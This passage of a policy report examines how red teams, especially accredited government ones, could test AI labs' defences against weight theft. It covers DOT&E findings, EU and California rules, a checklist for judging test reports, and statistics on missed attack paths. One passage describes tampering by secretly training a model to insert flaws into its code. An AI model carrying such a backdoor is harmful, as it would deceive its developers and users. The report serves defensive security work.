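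Accredited teams have several advantages over commercial ones. They may cross the boundaries between the department's networks with the approval of the officials responsible for each. The Defense Intelligence Agency gives team chiefs profiles of likely attackers, based partly on intercepted communications, while a company hired to test a bank must rely mostly on what it can find or buy. The NSA also runs a forum where teams share intelligence and techniques. The teams can work on radio links, control systems and weapons as well as ordinary computer networks.

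After a test, the department also requires the attacked organisation to remove any blocks on the team's internet addresses and destroy technical notes that would help defenders recognise the team next time. A private lab could adopt the same rule. Otherwise it might do better in its second test only because its staff had learned to spot one company's servers.

### How well the teams imitate states

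The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports to Congress on whether military systems work in realistic conditions. The office also pays for red teams to attack military commands, often during exercises, so it sees a lot of their work.

The findings of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, have been fairly consistent on red-team skill. In *Cybersecurity*, a chapter of its 2016 report, it said that demand for red teams had more than doubled and that they needed more expertise to imitate advanced adversaries. Two years later, it reported that many "master level" members had left for commercial jobs. According to C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon's red team hackers need more time, personnel and money* (2019), DOT&E questioned whether the teams could portray the more advanced threats planned for the following year.

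DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, from its report for 2019, described a "widening gap" between the red teams and hostile states. DOT&E warned that a test without a fully representative attacker may leave the defenders with a "false sense of confidence". DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*, from 2021, reported that the teams were "stretched thin by high demand". A year later, DOT&E still considered that persistent shortages of people and resources limited the teams' portrayal of hostile states.

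DOT&E wants more money for this work, so it has an interest in stressing shortages, but the department's independent Inspector General reached a similar conclusion about capacity in 2020. The audit, as quoted by sdquebec.ca, found that red teams "have not met current mission requests" and would not meet future ones. The Inspector General recommended a study of how many teams the department needs and how large each should be. DoD OIG's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* still listed that recommendation as open in 2024. By June 2026, DoD OIG listed four of the audit's recommendations as open, including one that asked a military command to deal with weaknesses red teams had already found.

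Congress also told officials to plan for enough red-team capacity and capability, including the ability to imitate countries with advanced cyber forces. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Section 1507*, requires yearly progress reports until 2031. DOT&E now lists the review and plan as complete, but that doesn't mean the teams have reached the capacity and capability they need.

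The latest figures are in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which covers more than 70 cyber assessments. The breakdown adds up to 72:

| Kind of assessment | Number |
|---|---|
| Special capabilities and projects | 17 |
| Effects on missions during exercises | 16 |
| Cooperative tests and tabletop exercises | 12 |
| Non-kinetic capabilities, such as cyber attacks and jamming | 12 |
| Physical security | 9 |
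| Long-duration campaigns | 6 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to an AI lab. In the physical tests, teams tried to enter secure facilities and, at several, found weaknesses that gave access to the networks. In the long campaigns, teams used access gained in one part of the world to prepare attacks in another, as a real state might. DOT&E had already concluded in 2016 that long campaigns were "far better" at imitating advanced states. Most commercial clients would hesitate to pay for a campaign that long.

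In the same report, DOT&E says that red teams are finding it harder to gain and keep access. One possible reason is that the defenders have improved. DOT&E saw measurable improvement in the defences of the command responsible for nuclear weapons, and Navy crews reported more of the incidents that red teams caused. But the teams may also have fallen behind, and DOT&E says they need more resources to increase their capability and capacity. When an AI lab's testers fail, the lab has to consider the same two explanations, with much less data to decide between them.

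DOT&E doesn't say how many people are on the teams or how many requests the teams turned down. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, another chapter of DOT&E's report, says that the department needs more trained testers and that cyber test teams need more expertise in cloud systems, unusual network protocols, radio interfaces and the use of AI in attack and defence. Cloud systems and AI are among the subjects that a team attacking an AI lab would most need to know.

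These teams may face less scrutiny in future. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that large staff cuts in 2025 had reduced DOT&E's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. If DOT&E's next reports contain fewer complaints about red teams, that may be because it has fewer people to look for problems.

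The record shows that a red team can pass the NSA's evaluation, receive Cyber Command's accreditation, and still fall short of the state attacker it is supposed to imitate. That doesn't make accredited teams weak. Much of the criticism concerns a shortage of people, and a team that DOT&E considers poorly resourced may still have better intelligence than any company.

### PASSI in France

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, approves private companies under a scheme called PASSI, the French abbreviation for information-security audit providers. PASSI is closer to CHECK than to the Pentagon's scheme because its companies sell audits to clients and aren't part of the armed forces.

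France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, qualifies security audit companies under its PASSI scheme for particular activities, which include penetration testing and reviews of a system's architecture, configuration, source code, and organisational and physical security. A company can be PASSI-qualified without being qualified for penetration testing, so buyers who want a penetration test need to check. The scheme also assesses individual auditors, through written and oral exams, in the activities they will perform.

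A stricter variant, PASSI LPM, is named after France's military programming law. It covers work for "operators of vital importance", the organisations that France considers indispensable, and adds requirements for protecting their sensitive information. These requirements reflect the client's sensitivity, so meeting them doesn't show that testers can imitate a more capable attacker.

The Pentagon doesn't publish a scale of attackers for its teams either. The NSA's evaluators may well give some teams higher scores than others, but under the instruction a team is either accredited or not. A lab that knew its testers came from an accredited military team still wouldn't know whether they could imitate an OC3 attacker or one closer to OC5.

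A government could assess red teams better than a private examiner can. The NSA, for example, watches foreign intelligence services at work, so it could judge how closely a team resembles one. It could even certify that a team can imitate a particular service's standard operations. It would presumably keep such a judgement secret, because publishing it would show the foreign service how much the NSA knew.

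### Legal routes into a private lab

Cyber Command's accreditation applies to the Defense Department's networks and does not authorize a team to attack a private company. To test a lab, the team would need consent from the lab and authority from its own government.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (2025) tells the department's components to include realistic, independent testing by an accredited red team in every contract for cloud services. In its report for 2023, DOT&E argued that such tests should cover the proprietary infrastructure that supports the department's part of a commercial cloud, and that the vendors would benefit too. It also urged officials to make sure the tests happened routinely, which suggests they didn't always.

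Suppose an AI lab sells its model to the Pentagon as a cloud service and keeps a copy of the weights on servers reserved for government work. The contract might allow a red team to attack those servers. If the team reached the weights, the lab would have a serious problem, because a thief needs only one copy. If the team failed, the lab would still know little about the security of its research cluster, where hundreds of employees might work with other copies of the same weights and the contract might give the team no access.

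A lab without such a contract would need a separate agreement on who pays if the team damages a training run, whether the team may keep anything it copies, and which agency may read the results.

### Eligible Receiver 97 as a model

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend that the US government set up a programme to fund periodic red-team exercises at leading AI companies. Their precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 Defense Department exercise in which an NSA red team simulated coordinated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The exercise exposed inadequate defences and, in their account, directly prompted the creation of what eventually became Cyber Command.

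The main concern is tampering, such as an attacker secretly training a model to insert flaws into the code it writes. Few teams are expert in both network intrusion and machine learning, so the work would be split. Intelligence agency teams would try to break into the lab's training data, computing clusters and development systems. Specialist companies would start with access to a model's development process and try to corrupt the model, using separate test equipment to avoid ruining a real training run.

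The first part is also a fair test of whether someone could steal model weights, since an intruder who controls the computing cluster has already done much of what stealing them requires. To complete the test, the team would also need to try to get a large dummy file out of the lab.

Banerjee and Aarne would first give the specialist companies full access and detailed knowledge of the defences, then take advantages away in later rounds. The lab would learn how much help an attacker needs to get past the defenders. That is more informative than a single pass or fail, and the intelligence teams could sensibly use the same method.

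The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. In the third year, the government could make participation compulsory for developers with large federal contracts or those it designates as critical infrastructure. It would classify the results but share anonymised lessons among the participants.

In the 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver, the NSA team used only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment, so the exercise didn't test the defences against a state's secret capabilities. A good commercial team might have found many of the same weaknesses. But it would have had difficulty getting permission to attack so many important systems, and officials would have found its report easier to ignore. A government exercise at AI labs might be worth running for similar reasons, even if the testers never used a secret tool.

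### The case against government testers

The most practical objection is capacity. By the second year of the proposal, the government might be testing five labs. Testing each one every quarter, as Nevo suggests for strategically important systems, would take 20 exercises a year, more than a quarter of the number of assessments DOT&E supported in 2025. Banerjee and Aarne want intelligence agencies to provide the break-in teams, so the work might not fall on the military's accredited teams. But the agencies and the military would probably recruit from the same small group of people, many of whom could earn more at a private company or an AI lab.

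The testers would also have good reason not to use their best tools. A lab that takes security seriously records what happens on its network, and its staff would want to study the attack afterwards. If the NSA used a zero-day there, it might lose a flaw that it was using against foreign targets. An intelligence agency will often decide that a better test of one lab isn't worth that loss. The lab might then believe it had withstood the best attack the NSA could mount, even though the testers had used only tools that the agency was willing to lose.

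A related conflict arises when the testers discover a new flaw in a product that the lab and thousands of other organisations use. The lab wants the maker to fix it, but the testers' agency might prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. Any agreement should specify in advance who decides whether to tell the maker, though a lab would have trouble checking that the agency had told it everything.

Some labs may not want a government inside their networks. The testers would learn where the model weights are and how to reach them, and customers abroad might reasonably ask what else the agency had seen. A company that depends on federal contracts could find it hard to refuse a test, even in the voluntary phase. These concerns are less serious if the lab controls the scope and supervises the testers closely, but that makes the attack less realistic.

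It makes sense to classify a report that explains how to steal from an AI lab, but secrecy would make the results less useful to everyone else. The engineers who need to fix a flaw might not have clearance to read about it, and outsiders might hear only that the exercise had taken place. The lab could imply that it had done well, and people who knew otherwise could not contradict it. An agreed public statement of the team's starting access, the length of the exercise and whether the team reached its objective would reduce this problem without revealing how the team got in.

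These objections are stronger against relying on government teams than against using them. A lab gains little from having an intelligence agency find a password in a shared folder, because a commercial team could find it sooner and without harming national security. Government teams have more to offer once the lab has closed the easy routes and wants to test the rest, especially physical entry, long campaigns and methods known only from secret intelligence. Even then, a failed attack by an accredited team would be some evidence that the lab could resist the operations the team could imitate, but DOT&E's reports give good reason to doubt that these include a leading state's best operations.

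## Judging a test of an AI lab's security

An AI lab can follow the main European and Californian rules on AI security without hiring a tester who holds any credential. Six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, but the published promises don't name a qualification. Financial regulators help decide who may run the tests they oversee at banks. No one has that role under these AI rules, so the people who read a lab's test results have to judge the testers themselves.

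### What the rules ask of testers

The European Union has a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires a lab that signs to set a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers it intends to keep out. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

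The lab's goal must cover insiders, "non-state external threats" and any other attackers the lab expects. The Code defines a non-state external threat in nearly the same terms as the outside attacker in RAND's OC3 grade, with a budget in euros instead of dollars. The lab has to include a foreign intelligence service only if it expects one to attack, though it must take into account how capable its models are and will become. A competent commercial red team could therefore test much of what the least ambitious goal requires, but only part of a goal that includes a hostile state.

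Signatories must also get assurance that their defences meet the goal. The Code lists frequent red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who find flaws in public-facing systems, periodic integrity tests of staff, and regular security reviews by independent outsiders. It doesn't require anyone who does this work to have a certificate, an accreditation or a minimum number of years' experience. It requires the outside reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which leaves the lab to judge its own expertise.

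The Code is stricter about people who test how a model behaves, such as whether it could help to make a weapon, than about people who test security by trying to steal the model. Only the first group has to meet published criteria. Outside evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are studying, experience of evaluating models, and good information security of their own. For evaluation teams in general, the Code suggests qualifications such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field.

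The reporting rules have the same gap. A signatory sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that describes its Security Goal and how its defences meet that goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. It must explain its choice of outside model evaluators but not its choice of security reviewers. It must also include "any available reports" from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, but a lab whose reviewers gave their findings only in a meeting might have nothing to include.

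*California SB 53* (2025) applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they secure unreleased model weights. These are separate items, so a lab could hire outsiders to study its model's dangerous abilities and leave weight security to its own staff. When a lab releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't set a qualification for those evaluators.

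SB 53 is more useful for holding a lab to its own commitments. It bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their own frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a lab's framework promises a yearly outside red-team test, the lab would take a legal risk if it falsely claimed to have held one. It is less clear whether the ban would cover an accurate announcement that left out how narrow the test was. Labs may also redact details to protect their security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

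In the United States, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 they are due to have minimum standards for internal controls meant to stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

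A company could apparently keep this promise by hiring an accountancy firm, a model evaluation group or a CREST member. Controls on what a model can reach may also make theft harder, but an auditor could check all of them without anyone trying to steal the weights. When a company announces its auditor in early 2027, readers can ask whether the auditor's contract covers weight security at all.

### What labs disclose

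None of these rules requires a lab to tell the public who tests its security. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares AI companies' public documents with each measure in the Code's third draft, so it is a good place to start looking for what a particular lab had published by mid-2025. A lab's published policy is still weak evidence about a test, because a lab can sincerely promise to use outside experts without saying whom it hired, for how long, or what they were hired to attack.

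Some information comes from the testers instead. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which provides red-teaming, security assessments and audits to leading AI labs and governments. The disclosure doesn't name the labs or say whether Irregular has tried to steal any of their weights. The paper also cites a 2025 publication by Anthropic and Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, on how to run models without exposing their weights. This shows that the two companies have worked together on security design, but not that Irregular has tested Anthropic's defences.

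The term "red-teaming" is also ambiguous. At an AI lab it often means trying to get a model to give harmful answers, which is useful work but involves no break-in. If a lab says that outside red teams tested a model before its release, a reader first needs to know whether they tested the model's behaviour or tried to break into the computers that hold it.

### A specification for elite red teams

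*AI Security Priorities*, which is mainly a ranked list of projects to improve AI security, includes writing a specification for top-tier red-team tests of AI labs. The specification would give labs and outsiders the detail that the rules leave out. It is needed because, according to Gekker and colleagues, commercial teams can generally imitate OC3 and some OC4 attackers, though often at a high price, but none can fully simulate OC5 attackers.

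This estimate is slightly more generous than placing a strong commercial team near OC3, but the two are compatible because a large commercial team with wide permission could plausibly match the smaller OC4 operations. The paper presents the estimate as expert judgement, not an experimental result. It doesn't independently confirm RAND's scale, because Nevo, Brass-Gershovich and Steratore co-wrote the paper and also worked on the scale.

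The specification would cover five subjects:

- *Team composition.* The team would need expertise in AI systems as well as ordinary security, so that it could attack the software that runs models, the training process and the saved copies of a model. It should also check whether an attacker could take over the lab's internal AI tools and use them to work faster.
- *Resources.* The specification would state how many person-years of elite expertise a test needs and how much money the team should have for its operations.
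- *Permissions.* It would say whether testers may run malicious code, deceive staff, test physical security, and use real or simulated human sources. It would also say when they may work without the security department's knowledge.
- *Issue resolution.* The lab would have deadlines, such as two weeks for urgent flaws and four weeks for high-priority ones, followed by a retest.
- *Accountability.* Someone would set criteria for choosing and approving red teams, and pay them in a way that rewards thorough work. For the most important tests, an outside body could check that the lab had acted on the findings.

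For tests at the OC5 level, Gekker and colleagues would use assumed breach, giving the team insiders' login details, physical access and a position on the network in place of a zero-day exploit. They recognise that labs may reject a specification that is too rigid, but one that is too vague could let a lab give the testers too little money and too many restrictions and still claim to comply.

A small number of people produced the ranking. Researchers from Irregular and RAND interviewed five experts, having invited 30, and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the serious efforts already under way. They then calculated:

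cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Before averaging, the researchers converted the importance ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. These values reflect the wording the experts saw, but they give a few enthusiasts a lot of influence. If one of 14 experts raises a rating from 4 to 5, the project's average rises by about 6 points (90 ÷ 14).

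The red-team specification is second in the paper's list of the most cost-effective projects, with a score of 1.27. It would be third if the list included a project to develop auditing protocols for AI companies (1.74), which was left out because it is already in the list of the most important projects. The specification scored only 18 for importance, while the lowest score in the top ten was about 35. The experts disagreed about its importance more than about that of any of the other 19 projects for which the paper gives figures.

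The specification did well because it looked fairly easy to write, because few people were already working on it, or both. Under the formula, dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives a combined figure for effort and existing work. That figure is about 14 for the specification (18 ÷ 1.27) and about 260 for a national strategy to deter the theft of AI, the project with the highest importance score. The ranking is a good reason for somebody to write a specification soon, but not strong evidence that the specification would improve security more than other projects.

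Irregular also has a commercial interest in the result, because it could sell more red-team tests if labs adopted the specification. Two of the specification's three authors co-founded Irregular and own shares in it, and Irregular's researchers helped to design the study. The paper declares all this. RAND showed the declaration to independent reviewers and asked them whether the method could have favoured the companies involved.

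This interest affects some conclusions more than others. A red-team company has little to gain from admitting that no company can fully simulate an OC5 attacker, so that statement is fairly credible. The proposal to approve elite teams in advance deserves more caution, because established companies might help write criteria that suit them. Most of the specification is easy to judge on its merits, and a reader can ask a lab for the same information today.

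### Seven steps for reading a test report

The order below matters because the attacker that a lab says it can resist determines how good the other evidence has to be.

| Step | What a certificate contributes | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The attacker claimed | Nothing | A plan from before the test that states the attacker's grade |
| 2. The people and their record | A minimum of competence and a code of conduct | Names, roles, references and past work |
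| 3. Time and budget | Nothing | Days worked by each person and money spent |
| 4. Permissions and exclusions | Some assurance that testers know the law and can work safely | The signed rules and a list of every place that holds the weights |
| 5. Objectives reached | Nothing | Logs, the starting access and any help given |
| 6. Detections | A little, if the examination scored stealth | The testers' and defenders' separate timelines |
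| 7. Fixes retested | Often enough for the retest itself | The date and result of each retest |

A lab may claim that it withstood "a state-level attack", which could mean anything from a stolen password to an operation at OC5, RAND's highest grade of attacker. To judge the claim, a reader needs to know which grade the lab means and, if the lab has signed the EU's Code, what its Security Goal says. The plan naming the attacker should date from before the test, because otherwise the lab could wait for the result and then claim that the testers imitated whichever attacker makes it look best.

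The certificates matter most at the second step, and even there they only set a minimum. The reader needs to know who did the hacking and what they have achieved against clients who had already fixed the obvious weaknesses. Some experienced testers can't discuss their past work because it was secret, but a former employer may still confirm their dates and role, and an earlier client may be willing to describe what they achieved. If the testers don't want their names published, the lab can give the names to an outside judge in confidence.

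For the third step, the reader needs the number of days worked and the budget. The budget should include specialist help, equipment and the cost of running AI models, since a team that spends heavily on AI agents may search more thoroughly than its headcount suggests. The reader can then compare these figures with the resources of the attacker the lab claims to have tested itself against. Two people working for a month aren't enough to support a claim of testing against OC4, whatever else is in the report.

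The EU's Code helps with the fourth step because it requires signatories to keep an internal register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. Suppose the register lists 40 locations and the testers had permission to attack six of them. Even an excellent test would leave at least 34 locations untested, and a thief could choose any of the 40. An outside judge should therefore ask to see the scope next to the register, or at least ask for the two totals. The judge should also ask what the lab added to the exclusions after the test began, since the lab may put something important out of bounds when a tester gets close to it.

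The fifth step is to work out how far the team got and from where. Logging in to a server that holds the weights is different from getting a large dummy file out of the building, and starting with an engineer's account is very different from starting outside. The report should also list weaknesses that the team found but couldn't exploit, and Gekker and colleagues want specifications to say how labs should handle these. Such weaknesses are especially relevant to state attackers, because a state could spend six months turning a flaw into a working attack when a commercial team might give up on it after two weeks.

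To judge how well the defenders detected the testers, the reader needs a timeline from each side. Suppose the testers entered on 3 March, set off an alarm on 9 March and lost their access on 20 March. The defenders' records should show whether they spent the 11 days after the alarm investigating it or had dismissed it as false. The reader also needs to know which staff were told about the test, because people who expect an attack will look harder. If the defenders caught the testers early and ended the exercise, the lab learned something good about its monitoring but very little about the defences further in.

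An ordinary certified tester is often good enough for the last step, retesting. Checking that a known flaw no longer works is a defined task on a defined system, which is close to what the examinations test. The tester should also try a few variations, because engineers sometimes block the exact attack in the report but leave the underlying weakness. If retests keep finding similar flaws, the lab may need to redesign the system. A report without retests mainly describes the lab's past security.

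### Two invented reports

Suppose a lab has reports on its security from two invented companies, Calder and Fenwick. Calder is CREST-accredited, while Fenwick is a small company set up by former state hackers who have never taken a commercial exam.

| | Calder | Fenwick |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker claimed | "A state-sponsored group" | OC4 |
| People | 4 testers, all certified, 2 with the CCRTS | 6 former state operators, none certified |
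| Time | 6 weeks, 100 working days | 9 months, 1,080 working days |
| Permission | Technical attacks on the office network | All systems and buildings, deception of staff, two suppliers that agreed to take part |
| Exclusions | Research cluster, buildings, deception of staff | Bribery, threats, employees' homes |
| Starting access | None | None for 6 months, then an engineer's account |
| Furthest point reached | An ordinary user's account | The last control before the weights could leave |
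| Detection | Day 3, by staff who knew about the test | Day 19, by staff who didn't |
| Fixes | 5 made, none retested | 9 made, all retested |

After either test, the lab could truthfully announce that independent experts had failed to steal its weights. But Calder's team was never allowed to try, because the weights were on the research cluster.

At most, Calder's report shows that four competent testers spent 100 working days attacking the office network from outside, by technical means alone, and didn't take control of it. One capable person with a few weeks, as in OC2, would probably struggle to do better by the same means. That person might still get in by sending a clerk a false invoice, which Calder wasn't allowed to do. The report provides almost no evidence about the weights, and its reference to a state-sponsored group adds nothing, because the team didn't have the time or permission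 to act like one.

Calder's certificates make the claim more believable. Without them, a reader might wonder whether the testers had only run a scanner and missed an obvious way in. But even if all four testers had held every CREST certificate, the claim would still cover only the office network.

Fenwick's report supports a much stronger claim. At 240 working days a year, its team put in 4.5 person-years, compared with five for an OC3 attacker with ten people and six months. The most we can fairly claim is that a skilled team with about as much labour as an OC3 attacker, wide permission and, for the last three months, an engineer's account failed to get a copy of the weights out. This is good evidence that the lab meets SL3.

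Fenwick's test is weaker evidence about OC4. A hundred people working for a year would put in about 22 times as much labour as Fenwick did, so the lab should claim at most that it resisted an attack comparable to a small OC4 operation. It shouldn't claim anything about OC5, because Fenwick's people no longer have a state's resources behind them.

All of this depends on whether Fenwick's testers are as skilled as they claim. "Former state operator" could describe someone who spent ten years breaking into foreign networks or someone who did routine IT support. A certificate would have ruled out the second, so without one the reader needs references and an account of each person's role. Fenwick's report also provides evidence of the team's skill. If the team got into the office network by finding a previously unknown flaw in up-to-date software, it has shown a skill that none of the main red-team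 examinations requires. If it found only what a scanner would have found, its failure to reach the weights is weaker evidence that they are secure.

The lab also took more risk with Fenwick, whose people have never sat an examination on the law or the safe handling of live systems. Before a nine-month test like this, a lab should get equivalent assurances through background checks, insurance, a detailed contract and a person with the authority to stop the test. These precautions protect the lab, but they don't affect how strong the result is as evidence about attackers.

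The comparison would be different if Calder's permission had included the research cluster and its testers had copied out a dummy weights file in the second week. Fenwick's nine months of failure couldn't outweigh that success. The lab would have to close the route, have somebody retest it, and find out how Fenwick had missed it.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

The overlap between two teams' reports gives a rough idea of how much both teams missed. The teams need to have the same scope, unlike Calder and Fenwick above. Suppose one team finds 12 attack paths (sequences of steps from a starting point to an agreed objective), another finds 10, and four paths appear in both reports.

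The second team found 4 of the first team's 12 paths, or one third. If it was equally good at finding all the other paths, its 10 paths are about one third of the total, so there are about 30:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

Together, the teams found 18 different paths (12 + 10 − 4), which leaves about 12 that neither found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

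The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. With three shared paths instead of four, it would have been 40, and with five it would have been 24. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimate for four from 30 to about 28. The lab also has to decide in advance what counts as the same path. If two paths share four of their five steps, one analyst might count them as one path and another as two, which could change the estimate by more than the correction does.

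The second team shouldn't see the first team's report, or it will find the same paths too easily. If the lab closes those paths before the second test, the second team will find too few of them. The lab can have both teams test at the same time, though the defenders may then struggle to tell them apart. If the teams test one after the other, the lab can keep an unrepaired copy of the less sensitive systems for the second team. It shouldn't leave a route to the real weights open for months to improve a statistic.

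The calculation assumes that a path found by one team is no more or less likely than any other path to be found by the second team. But two commercial teams often have similar training, use the same tools and look in the same places, so they will share more paths than independent teams would. Because the calculation divides by the number of shared paths, the estimate comes out too low.

For example, suppose 30 paths can be found with the methods both teams use, and another 30 depend on tampering with hardware or recruiting an employee, which neither team tries. The teams could still find 12 and 10 paths, with four in common. The estimate would be 30, because the calculation only covers paths the teams had some chance of finding. The true total would be 60, with 42 paths unseen instead of 12.

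Differences in difficulty between paths have a similar effect, even if the teams never communicate. Suppose there are 20 easy paths and 40 hard ones, and each team finds half of the easy paths and 5% of the hard ones. Each team finds 12 on average (10 + 2). Both teams find about five of the same paths, nearly all easy, so the estimated total is about 28 (12 × 12 ÷ 5.1), less than half of the true 60. The missing paths are mostly the hard ones, which a state is best placed to find.

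The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on web applications and the other on buildings, they may find only one path in common, and the estimate would rise to 120. The lab should therefore give both teams the same objectives and permissions but let them choose their own methods.

Gekker and colleagues want specifications to ensure that teams use diverse attack strategies across exercises. Hiring two companies may not achieve this if their testers took the same courses or rely on the same AI model. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI agents trained on similar data probably have the same blind spots. Two red teams that rely on such agents could therefore miss the same attack paths. A certified commercial team and a team of former state operators would probably make a better pair than two companies whose testers all passed the same examination. If the second team is less similar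 to the first, the lab should expect the two teams to find fewer of the same paths and the estimate to be higher, even though its security hasn't changed.
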